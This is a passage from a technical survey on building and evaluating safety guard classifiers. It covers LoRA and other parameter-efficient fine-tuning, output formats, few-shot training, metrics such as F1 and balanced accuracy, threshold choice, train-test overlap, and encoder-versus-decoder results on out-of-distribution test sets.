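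Published learning rates are therefore a poor guide. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained a good guard at 0.001, the same rate at which the encoder above fell to 68.0%. They used rank 8 and α = 16, adapted only the upper half of the layers, and raised the rate gradually at the start before lowering it. *AEGIS* (2024), the predecessor of Aegis 2.0, reports a rate a thousand times lower, 0.000001, for a LoRA guard trained on 11,000 examples. That guard started from Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, which had already learned a similar task. A developer who copies a published rate without trying a few others may wrongly conclude that LoRA works badly when the problem is the rate.

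### Other ways to train few weights

QLoRA (Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) stores the frozen weights at lower precision, typically 4 bits each instead of 16, and trains LoRA matrices on top. This cuts the memory those weights need to about a quarter, so a single graphics card is enough to adapt a much larger decoder. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) covers many other variants, including ones that mix several sets of LoRA matrices to handle new tasks.

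Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and trains a few vectors that the developer places in front of the text, as if they were extra words. It uses even fewer weights than LoRA, but the vectors take up some of the model's input length, and Hu and colleagues found the closely related method of prefix tuning hard to train. Adapter layers are small new layers inserted between the existing ones. Unlike LoRA matrices, they cannot be merged into the model's existing weights. Adapter layers made a small decoder 21% to 30% slower when Hu and colleagues processed one 128-token text at a time, and guard models often process texts one at a time.

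### Three forms of output

A chat model produces text, so a developer has to decide how to get a label from it. Alderete and colleagues compared three ways to do this with the same decoder. In the table, h is the vector the decoder produces at its last layer.

| Output | What turns h into an answer | Where the loss falls | How to get a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | A new layer with one output per label | On the label, once per text | Softmax over the head's outputs |
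| Verdict word | The pretrained output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary | On the verdict word and an end marker | Compare the probabilities of the two verdict words |
| Verdict, then a reason | The same pretrained output layer | On the verdict and every token of the reason | The same comparison, made at the verdict word |

A classification head works much as it does on an encoder, except that the decoder's vector comes from the last token, the only one whose vector is computed from the whole text. The head's weights start out random, and all of them are trained. In this experiment the head was a two-layer network with about a million weights, in addition to the eight million in the LoRA matrices. The rest of the model only has to produce vectors that make violations easy to separate from permitted texts.

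To make the model answer with a verdict word, the developer wraps the text in a short instruction that ends with a cue such as "VERDICT:" and trains the model to continue with "safe" or "unsafe". This adds no new layer, and the pretrained output layer stays frozen under LoRA, so the adapters have to change h until that layer scores the right word highest out of 50,368. An advantage of this format is that the instruction can include the policy, as it does for guard models such as Roblox Guard and CoPE.

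The generated word alone gives only a yes or a no. To get a score, the developer reads the probabilities behind it. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.56 and "safe" 0.14, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens such as "harmful". The score is

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, did this with the words "yes" and "no". Accepting whichever word the model writes amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a company that wants to catch more violations, or flag fewer permitted texts, needs the probabilities, which some services don't return. Each word should also be a single token. In the vocabulary that Alderete and colleagues used, "Safe" is one token and "Unsafe" is two, so they wrote both in lower case. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) argues that the raw token scores of many such guards are uncalibrated,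 so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of a violation. Scores from a classification head can also be uncalibrated.

### A reason written after the verdict

The third option is to train the model to write a verdict and then a one-sentence reason, such as "unsafe. The text tells a 61-year-old how much of their savings to put into a bond fund." Aegis 2.0 doesn't include reasons, so Alderete and colleagues showed a model with 8 billion weights each training prompt and its human label, and had it write one. The loss is then computed on an average of 37 tokens per example, including one for the verdict.

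It may seem odd that a reason could improve a verdict that comes before it. Write v for the verdict, x for the text and w₁, …, wₘ for the tokens of the reason. The probability that training tries to raise splits into two parts:

log P(v, w₁, …, wₘ | x) = log P(v | x) + Σₜ log P(wₜ | x, v, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

When the decoder is in use, it calculates P(v | x) before it generates the reason, so the reason cannot change the verdict, and a developer who needs only a label can stop the model after one word. During training, however, both parts of the sum depend on the same LoRA matrices. To predict "a 61-year-old" and "their savings", the model has to represent those details of the text well, and it uses the same representation to predict the verdict.

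The experiment supports this account at least in part. With LoRA, a decoder trained to write only a verdict had a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on the test set, and one trained to add a reason reached 82.7%. Alderete and colleagues then replaced the reasons to see what about them mattered. Adding the same sentence after every verdict gave 78.2%, so the extra length did not help. Reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave 81.1%, and reasons borrowed regardless of label gave 80.3%. Part of the benefit therefore depends on a reason that fits the prompt, but a surprising amount remains without one. The 4-point gain may also be overstated, because halving the learning rate improved the verdict-only model by 1.7 points and they did not retrain the other model at the lower rate.

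A classification head scored 78.0% under the same conditions, too close to the verdict word's 78.7% to tell which is better. A developer can reasonably choose between them on convenience. A head gives a score directly, while a verdict word makes it easier to supply the policy as text.

Moderators could be misled if they read the generated reasons as explanations of the verdicts. The two nearly always agree, since another classifier in this study could recover the verdict from the reason alone 97.6% of the time. But the model generates its verdict before the reason, and it would presumably write an equally fluent reason for a wrong verdict. Some guard models generate the reasoning first, which lets it affect the verdict. The user then has to wait for the whole explanation, and an error in the reasoning can carry over into the verdict.

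### One decoder for chatting and guarding

A company that runs its own chatbot already has a decoder in memory, and *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) uses that decoder as the base of the guard. The model scores a text for harm when the LoRA matrices are switched on and a classification head replaces the original output layer. Switching the matrices off and restoring the original layer makes the chatbot work exactly as before. The guard adds 3 million weights to a chat model with 1 billion, whereas a separate guard such as Llama Guard 3 adds 1 or 8 billion.

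The LoRA-Guard models were trained on about 25,000 exchanges from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot responses with human labels for 14 kinds of harm. On held-out exchanges from the same dataset, the smallest LoRA-Guard model caught 85% of the violations and flagged 16% of the permitted texts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 52% and flagged 3%. Part of that difference comes from the models' different thresholds for flagging a text, but LoRA-Guard also ranked the texts better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 against 0.89. The comparison favours LoRA-Guard because it was trained on BeaverTails and its labels, while Llama Guard 3 was not.

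The order reversed on a test set published by OpenAI, which uses different definitions of harm. The smallest LoRA-Guard had an area of 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the larger Llama Guard 3, and it flagged 52% of the permitted texts, compared with 17%. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to BeaverTails' low threshold for labeling something harmful. If they are right, much of the over-flagging comes from the change in the definition of harm rather than from the change in texts. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, all the guards they trained or ran did poorly, with areas between 0.17 and 0.40.

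LoRA-Guard still needs a separate pass through the decoder to check a text. Zibakhsh and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation with a guard that runs alongside a chat model of 600 million weights and reuses most of the calculations the chat model has already done. The guard scores the response at every token, so an application can stop an answer partway through. It adds 3.5% to the time per token, compared with 86% for a separate guard of the same size. Training it required labels for positions within a response as well as for whole responses. To get the position labels, the researchers used another guard model to mark where the harmful content began, then labelled the sampled positions before that point as safe and those after it as unsafe.

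The guard has 2.43 million trained weights, over a million of them in its classification head. It averaged an F1 of 81.4 on responses, against 80.4 for the separate guard and 77.6 for a probe, which classifies the chat model's internal vectors without adapting them. The lead over the probe suggests that adapting the decoder improves detection beyond what a head alone can achieve, although the guard and the probe had different training data. Elesedy and colleagues also found that their LoRA matrices improved on a head alone. Both the guard and the probe require access to the chat model's weights, so a company that rents its chatbot from another provider cannot use them.

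### How few labelled examples can be enough

Because LoRA and prompt tuning change so few weights, researchers hoped these methods would also need few labelled texts. Mozes and colleagues called the resulting models "agile classifiers". They envisaged a small organisation labelling a few dozen texts under its own policy, training a classifier within a day, and repeating the process when the policy changed. They prompt-tuned two large models of the time, T5 XXL with 11 billion weights and PaLM with 62 billion.

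One test used offensive messages that people had written to fool an earlier classifier. PaLM reached an F1 of 0.77 after training on 80 examples, compared with 0.67 for an encoder trained on 24,000. T5 XXL scored 0.18 with 80 examples, but with 2,000 both it and PaLM scored 0.91. A larger pretrained model seems to need far fewer labeled examples, presumably because it can already come close to telling offensive messages from others. With 80 examples, PaLM scored lower on conversations with several turns, between 0.60 and 0.71.

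The figure of 80 somewhat understates the labelled data used in these tests, because Mozes and colleagues used up to 500 further labelled examples as a validation set to decide when to stop training. A small organisation with only 80 labelled examples would have to choose its settings with almost no data to check them against, or take some of the 80 away from training.

They also tested PaLM on a task closer to a value rule, judging whether an answer to a controversial question is written from a neutral point of view. After training on 80 examples, PaLM did as well as individual human annotators. But the whole dataset had only 150 answers, all written by a single expert, so the test answers were few and very similar to the training ones.

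Google later published a tutorial that applies the idea with LoRA to Gemma, its family of open decoders. The tutorial uses ETHOS, a small collection of online comments labelled for hate speech. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.80 with 200 training examples and about 0.84 with 800. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random permitted text, rose from 0.78 to 0.88. The extra examples improved the ranking of texts more than the change in F1 reflects, and a developer relies on that ranking when moving the threshold later.

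In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) considered a company that has plenty of labels for its old rules but only five examples of a new one. One of their two datasets contains everyday actions that people rated on a five-point scale from very bad to very good, sorted under five moral themes such as harm and fairness. They trained PaLM on four of the themes and treated the fifth as the new rule. They then drew five examples of it at random, found the 100 most similar examples under the old rules, and trained on all 105 with prompt tuning. The table gives the average F1, in per cent, for each theme when it was the new rule.

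| Training for the new rule | Harm | Fairness | Betrayal | Degradation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| 5 examples, LoRA | 32.1 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.1 | 21.3 |
| 5 and 100 random old ones, prompt tuning | 31.5 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 20.1 |
| 5 and 100 similar old ones, full fine-tuning | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| 5 and 100 similar old ones, prompt tuning | 38.4 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 36.1 |

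Training on five examples alone helped little, whatever the method. Most of the gain came from choosing similar old examples, which could be found as well by counting shared words as by using a more elaborate measure. On the other dataset, Wikipedia comments with labels such as "threat" and "insult", the method raised the ROC-AUC by 9 to 13 points over prompt tuning with five examples.

The scores improved, but the final scores in the table are still low, even allowing for the difficulty of choosing among five ratings. The new rules also partly overlapped with the old ones. In the Wikipedia data, the labels "toxic" and "obscene" have a correlation of 0.68, so a model trained on one has already learned much of what it needs for the other. Borrowing the most similar old examples could make the classifier less accurate for the bank whose policy now permits suggestions to groups, because the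 new rule reverses the labels of those examples.

These experiments used older models. Newer decoders are pretrained on much more text, so the model size at which 80 or 200 labels are enough has probably fallen. Researchers building guard models have made little use of this. In 2026, Alderete and colleagues used every usable training prompt in Aegis 2.0, and Zibakhsh and colleagues trained on about 110,000 labelled prompts and 102,000 labelled responses.

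## How accuracy and F1 are measured on familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers compute most scores for a policy classifier from four counts. Suppose a bank tests its investment-advice classifier on 10,000 labelled texts, half of them violations, and gets these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 4,500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) |
| Permitted texts | 250 (false positives) | 4,750 (true negatives) |

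Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, derive 22 metrics from such a table. Research on policy classifiers mostly uses these six:

| Metric | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts labelled correctly | 9,250 / 10,000 = 0.925 |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are violations | 4,500 / 4,750 = 0.947 |
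| Recall | Share of violations flagged | 4,500 / 5,000 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | Share of permitted texts flagged | 250 / 5,000 = 0.05 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 9,000 / 9,750 = 0.923 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of permitted texts passed | (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925 |

TP, FP and FN stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Its formula does not include true negatives.

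Two other metrics use the classifier's scores, not just its decisions. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted text. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of violations caught when the threshold is set to flag a chosen share of permitted texts, often 1%.

### The effect of prevalence

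Suppose the classifier still catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of permitted texts, but violations become rarer.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.92 | 0.925 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.945 | 0.667 | 0.77 | 0.925 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.950 | 0.154 | 0.26 | 0.925 | 0.02 |

At 1%, the 10,000 texts contain 100 violations. The classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 permitted texts, so most flagged texts are permitted. F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.26 although the classifier is exactly as good at recognising each kind of text as before. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

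F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f)

A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of texts that are violations, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On the Aegis 2.0 test set as Alderete and colleagues used it, 52.8% of prompts are unsafe, so flagging everything scores 0.69. On ToxicChat, where 7.3% of prompts are toxic, it scores 0.14. An F1 of 0.69 is therefore respectable on ToxicChat but no better than flagging everything on Aegis 2.0. Comparing F1 scores from two test sets requires knowing how common violations are in each, and a fall in F1 on unfamiliar text may come entirely from violations being rarer there.

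Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. Labelling every ToxicChat prompt as safe gives 92.7% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for permitted texts. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that macro-F1 also depends on prevalence. In the earlier example, it falls from 0.92 to 0.62 as prevalence drops from 50% to 1%.

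*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes balanced accuracy as accuracy adjusted for prevalence. It is the accuracy the classifier would have if the two classes were equally common, which makes it better than F1 for comparing results across test sets. But it stays constant only if recall and the false-positive rate do, and both can change when the texts themselves change.

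Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to which classifier a company should run. It gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of the false-positive rate, however rare violations are. Suppose a more cautious classifier catches 75% of violations and flags 1% of permitted texts. Its balanced accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.925 for the first classifier. But in 10,000 texts with 100 violations, it misses 15 more violations and wrongly flags 99 permitted texts instead of 495. Its F1 is 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the first classifier. At 50% prevalence, the first classifier has the higher F1, 0.92 compared with 0.85. The better choice depends on the prevalence and on how harmful a missed violation is relative to a false alarm, and neither metric includes that relative harm.

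### Test sets with only one kind of text

Some test sets contain only violations. False positives are impossible on these sets, so precision is 1 whenever the classifier flags anything, and F1 is 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall. A recall of 0.80 gives an F1 of 0.89, and a program that flags everything gets a perfect score. Recall on such a set means little without a false-positive rate measured on permitted texts, preferably ones that resemble the violations.

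Sets of only permitted texts have the opposite weakness, because a model that flags almost nothing scores well on them. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen guard models on it, and the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma did best, passing 98% of the prompts. On six other test sets that mix safe and unsafe texts, its average F1 was only 35.7, because it flagged very little at the threshold used. WildGuard, another open guard model, had an average F1 of 84.8 on those sets but wrongly flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts, so a high F1 on mixed sets doesn't rule out frequent false alarms on harmless text that looks harmful.

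### Choosing a threshold

Developers choose a threshold on the validation set, usually by one of two rules. One is to take the threshold with the highest F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of flagged texts and the number of violations. If a text has probability q of being a violation, flagging it adds 2q to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the best possible F1 is 0.92, the best threshold is 0.46.

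That threshold depends on how common violations are in the validation set. When violations are rarer, the best possible F1 is lower, which lowers the probability at which flagging is worthwhile. The old scores also become too high, as in the earlier example of the phrase "you should buy".

The other rule is to fix a false-positive rate. To allow 5%, the developer scores the permitted validation texts and sets the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. Changes in the permitted texts affect this rule, though changes in prevalence do not. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such thresholds transfer, using detectors that read a chat model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's safety training). They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to harmless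 prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model.

This is far more than sampling error would explain. If the new prompts came from the same source as the 200 validation prompts, the true false-positive rate would usually be between 2% and 8%. The real users' prompts must have generally scored higher than the validation prompts. Although the detectors are not text classifiers, a policy classifier could have the same problem because the threshold works the same way for any score.

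A stricter target also requires more validation texts. At a 1% target, a threshold set on 200 prompts depends on the two highest scores. Setting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic is also risky. If 1% of live texts are violations and the developer flags the top 1% of scores, violations may make up much of that 1%, and the threshold will then be too high.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a product that screens prompts for attacks, uses one threshold for all its datasets and a target false-positive rate of 1%. It also finds the threshold that would meet the target for each source and reports how widely these thresholds vary. This is an easy way to check whether one threshold is enough. It also helps to check the resulting false-positive rates, because a difference of 0.02 between thresholds can change them considerably if most permitted texts have scores close together.

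### A misplaced threshold or a worse ranking

A low score on unfamiliar text can have two different causes. The threshold may be in the wrong place for the new source, or the classifier may no longer give violations higher scores than permitted texts. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 produces these scores on three sources:

| Source | Scores of three violations | Scores of three permitted texts | Recall at 0.5 | ROC-AUC |
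|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| New forum | 0.36, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| New chatbot | 0.90, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |

On the forum, the classifier catches no violations, but lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix this completely. On the chatbot, no threshold works well, because catching all three violations means also flagging two of the three permitted texts. A few labelled examples may be enough to adjust a threshold, but fixing the ranking usually takes further training or a different model.

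ROC-AUC distinguishes the two causes only if researchers compute it separately for each source. The ranking is perfect within each source, but pooling the familiar texts with the forum texts lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.89 because some familiar permitted texts score higher than some forum violations.

A more direct test is to choose the best threshold using the new test labels. The result is too optimistic to report as performance, but it shows how much of the loss a better threshold could recover. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports this test on models that read images as well as text. Small classifiers called probes, trained on one public benchmark, had an average recall of 6% to 14% on others after the researchers reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Choosing the threshold with the test labels raised this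 only to between 7% and 15%, while probes trained on the new benchmark reached 34% to 89%. Almost all of the loss in that experiment therefore came from how the probes ranked the examples.

A good ROC-AUC does not guarantee good recall at the threshold a company will use, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates, including ones no company would tolerate. Na compared a ModernBERT encoder with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Their average F1 scores were close, at 82.9 and 82.1. When each could flag at most 1% of permitted texts, the encoder caught 44.8% of violations and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard gave so many texts scores near 0 or 1 that its scores did little to separate the highest-scoring texts. Rescaling the scores would not help, because it would not change their order.

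### When F1 and ranking favour different guards

The comparison by Lek and colleagues shows how much the threshold can affect a ranking of guard models. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, starts from a language model with 8 billion weights that learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To judge a text, LLaDA-Guard hides some of its words and estimates how likely they are, once with the text labelled "unsafe" and once with it labelled "safe". It does this for several random choices of hidden words and takes the difference:

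s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The classifier flags a text if s is above 0, where s is the natural log of the text's estimated probability among unsafe texts divided by its estimated probability among safe texts. This threshold assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text is unsafe are s + ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of texts that are unsafe. If 1% of texts are unsafe and the estimated probabilities are accurate, a text is more likely unsafe than safe only when s is above ln 99, or about 4.6.

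The researchers compared the guards by F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (equivalent to s = 0 for LLaDA-Guard) and by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. Qwen3Guard had the highest average AUPRC, and LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test set | AUPRC, Qwen3Guard 8B | AUPRC, LLaDA-Guard | F1, Qwen3Guard 8B | F1, LLaDA-Guard |
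|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 89.79 | 84.52 | 68.87 | 77.55 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 86.15 | 85.68 | 68.45 | 75.13 |
| Average of six sets | 94.06 | 92.66 | 82.75 | 84.91 |

On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard ranks the prompts better by 5 points, but its F1 is almost 9 points lower. Lek and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because a company often does not know the prevalence it would need to tune one. That is reasonable, and someone who has to use a guard without labelled data should care about F1 at the default threshold. A company that can label a few hundred of its own texts should give more weight to the ranking, since it can move the threshold.

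Qwen3Guard's default also depended partly on the researchers' choice of mode. The model labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Lek and colleagues ran only strict mode, which they describe as the stronger one. Qwen (2025) reports loose-mode F1 scores of 82.8 on ToxicChat and 81.3 on OpenAI's set, both higher than LLaDA-Guard's. Qwen3Guard's low F1 on these two sets therefore seems to come from counting controversial texts as unsafe.

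### Choosing the better mode for each test set

Qwen in turn reports an average that favours its own model. For each benchmark it takes whichever mode scored higher, then averages those scores. These are the F1 scores of the 8-billion-weight model on seven sets of English prompts:

| Test set | Strict | Loose | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
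| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

Qwen3Guard's published average of 90.0 depends on switching modes between benchmarks. With the same mode throughout, it averages at most 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 that PolyGuard, the best rival in the comparison, averages with a single setting.

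Qwen marks the average with an asterisk and explains how it was calculated. Its reason for having two modes is sound, because the benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis labels borderline prompts as unsafe, while OpenAI's set is more permissive. A company that knows its own policy could pick the matching mode. But Qwen chose the mode using the test labels and did not adjust the rival guards' thresholds to suit each benchmark. A fairer method would choose the mode on validation data and allow every guard the same adjustment. Choosing the better mode raises the average much less for chatbot responses, where the benchmarks' policies differ less. Strict mode alone averages 83.6 on these, and the better of the two modes averages 83.9.

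Taking the best of several results raises the score even when the settings are equally good, because one of them will score higher on the test set by chance. Alderete and colleagues estimated that picking the best of five learning rates on the test set would add 1.03 points by chance alone.

### Keeping training texts out of the test set

A test on unfamiliar text is reliable only if the model has not seen the text in training. Of the 219 Aegis 2.0 test prompts that also appear in the training data, 34 have a different label there, so a model that had memorised the training labels would get 185 right, or 84%. The overlap would raise that model's overall accuracy by only about half a point if it were 80% accurate on the other usable test prompts, but by almost 3 points if it were 60% accurate on them. Among models that memorise, overlap therefore helps weak ones more than good ones, which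 is a particular problem when comparing models.

The 34 conflicting labels also allow a rough estimate of how often labels are wrong. If the two labels on each repeated prompt are independent and equally likely to be wrong, each would have to be wrong about 8% of the time for them to disagree 15.5% of the time. Even a perfect classifier would then score only about 92% on this test set. Repeated prompts may not be typical, but the estimate is a reason to be cautious about small differences between high scores.

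The training data also contains duplicates, with only 23,076 different prompts in 29,095 rows. One file of 5,000 rows repeats unsafe prompts from the rest of the data, which raises the share of unsafe rows from 50.7% to 59.1%. A classifier trained on all the rows may learn to flag too many prompts, and removing duplicates from the test set will not correct that.

Matching identical texts is not enough if the data contain several texts about the same thing. Suppose the bank collects ten chatbot answers to "Should I move my pension into bonds?" and splits them at random. The classifier will probably have seen other answers to the same question in training. If most of them were violations, it can score well by recognising the question. Splitting by source question avoids this by keeping all ten answers on the same side. Paraphrases and translations of a text should stay together too.

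Guard models rely on the prompt even when they should be judging the response. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard. A random split would hide this weakness, because prompts seen in training would also help predict the labels in the test set. Another safeguard is to include a safe and an unsafe response to every test prompt, as Lek and colleagues did with one of their datasets, so that the prompt alone does not reveal the label.

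Test sets from other sources need the same checks. Alderete and colleagues found that about a third of the prompts in one such set, taken from online forums, were also in the Aegis 2.0 training data. Outsiders cannot check for overlap when a guard model's developers have not released its training data.

### Seeds, confidence intervals and equivalence margins

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different classifiers. A number called the seed determines the random choices, such as the starting weights of a new classification head and the order of the training texts. Changing the seed can affect results much more on unfamiliar text. Across 15 seeds, one of Alderete and colleagues' encoders had a standard deviation of 0.4 points in balanced accuracy on familiar prompts and 8.8 points in the share of harmless-but-alarming prompts it flagged. A single run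 therefore gives very little information about performance on the harmless-but-alarming prompts, and even an average over three seeds would have a standard error of about 5 points.

Scores are also uncertain because a different sample of test texts would have given different scores. An accuracy a measured on n texts has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). At 83% accuracy on 1,709 prompts, the standard error is 0.9 points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±1.8 points. For recall, the sample size is the number of violations. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 violations, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, even if the test set also has 9,900 permitted texts.

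The confidence interval for F1 has no equally simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw texts from the test set at random, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. They recalculate F1 on it, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the test set has several answers to each question, they should draw questions instead and include all the answers to each one. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, since ten answers to one question provide less information than answers to ten questions. Random seeds and the choice of test texts are separate sources of uncertainty, and an interval calculated over one does not cover the other.

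These calculations put some published rankings in doubt. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 in its comparison, at 84.91, but WildGuard scored 84.83. That 0.08-point lead is too small to show that LLaDA-Guard is better, because in Na's experiments, changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 0.26 points in average F1 across a similar group of benchmarks.

To show that two methods are equally good, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, called the equivalence margin, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. If it lies entirely outside, they are not. If it lies partly inside, the result is inconclusive. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough to show equivalence, because a small or noisy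 experiment will often miss a real difference.

Before comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on an encoder, Alderete and colleagues set a margin of ±2 points, within which a difference would be too small to matter. At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The lead was probably real, but it may have been too small to matter, since part of the interval is below 2 points. After they tuned both learning rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with an interval from no difference to a lead of 0.75, well inside the margin.

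### What a result on unfamiliar text should include

At a minimum, a report of an out-of-distribution result should give:

- The source and period of the texts, the policy the annotators applied, and how the researchers removed overlap with the training data.
- The numbers of violations and permitted texts. If the set has only one kind, a matching test on the other kind should accompany it.
- All four counts at a threshold fixed before anyone looked at the test labels, with an explanation of how it was chosen. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate on texts like those the system will meet in use.
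- ROC-AUC for each source separately, and recall at a stated low false-positive rate, so that readers can tell a misplaced threshold from a worse ranking.
- Recall for each main kind of violation. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high ROC-AUC that missed most examples of a particular kind of attack.
- The same metrics for the same model on familiar text, with the number of seeds, the spread between them and confidence intervals.

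A paper with room for only three numbers should report recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence. A reader can use these to calculate accuracy, precision, F1 and balanced accuracy, and to work out what precision and F1 would be at another prevalence if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same. F1 alone is not enough to calculate the other measures or to adjust for a different prevalence.

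## Encoders and adapted decoders compared on text from other sources

When an encoder and a decoder have the same size and pretraining text, the encoder classifies familiar sentences a few points better. Three studies from 2026 test whether this also holds for policy violations and for text from other sources. Alderete and colleagues ran the most controlled study, so it is the best guide to choosing between the two designs. The other two compare small encoders with much larger guard models. That is closer to the choice a company faces, but the models differ in more ways, so the results are harder to interpret.

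### A matched encoder and decoder

Alderete and colleagues trained their 400-million-weight encoder and decoder to label prompts as safe or unsafe, in one pass through 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. They repeated each combination of model, training method and output format with 15 seeds, or nine where the decoder also wrote a reason. For comparison, they tested Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a chat model about twenty times larger, without training it. They gave it only a short instruction to answer "unsafe" if the prompt requested harmful content.

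Three test sets came from other sources. WildJailbreak supplied 15,000 synthetic prompts, about half of them harmful, some written plainly and others rewritten in the style of a jailbreak. ToxicChat supplied 10,165 prompts from real users. OR-Bench supplied 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for a scene in which a scientist runs hypothetical experiments safely. It also supplied 655 toxic prompts, used to check that a model does not label everything harmless.

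The first three columns of figures in the table give balanced accuracy as a percentage, where guessing scores 50%. The last two give the percentage of OR-Bench prompts flagged.

| Model and output | Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench flagged | Toxic OR-Bench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
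| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 | 89.0 |
| Decoder, head, full fine-tuning | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 72.4 |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, verdict word, full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Decoder, verdict word, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full fine-tuning | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 93.0 |
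| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Untrained 8B, verdict word | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |
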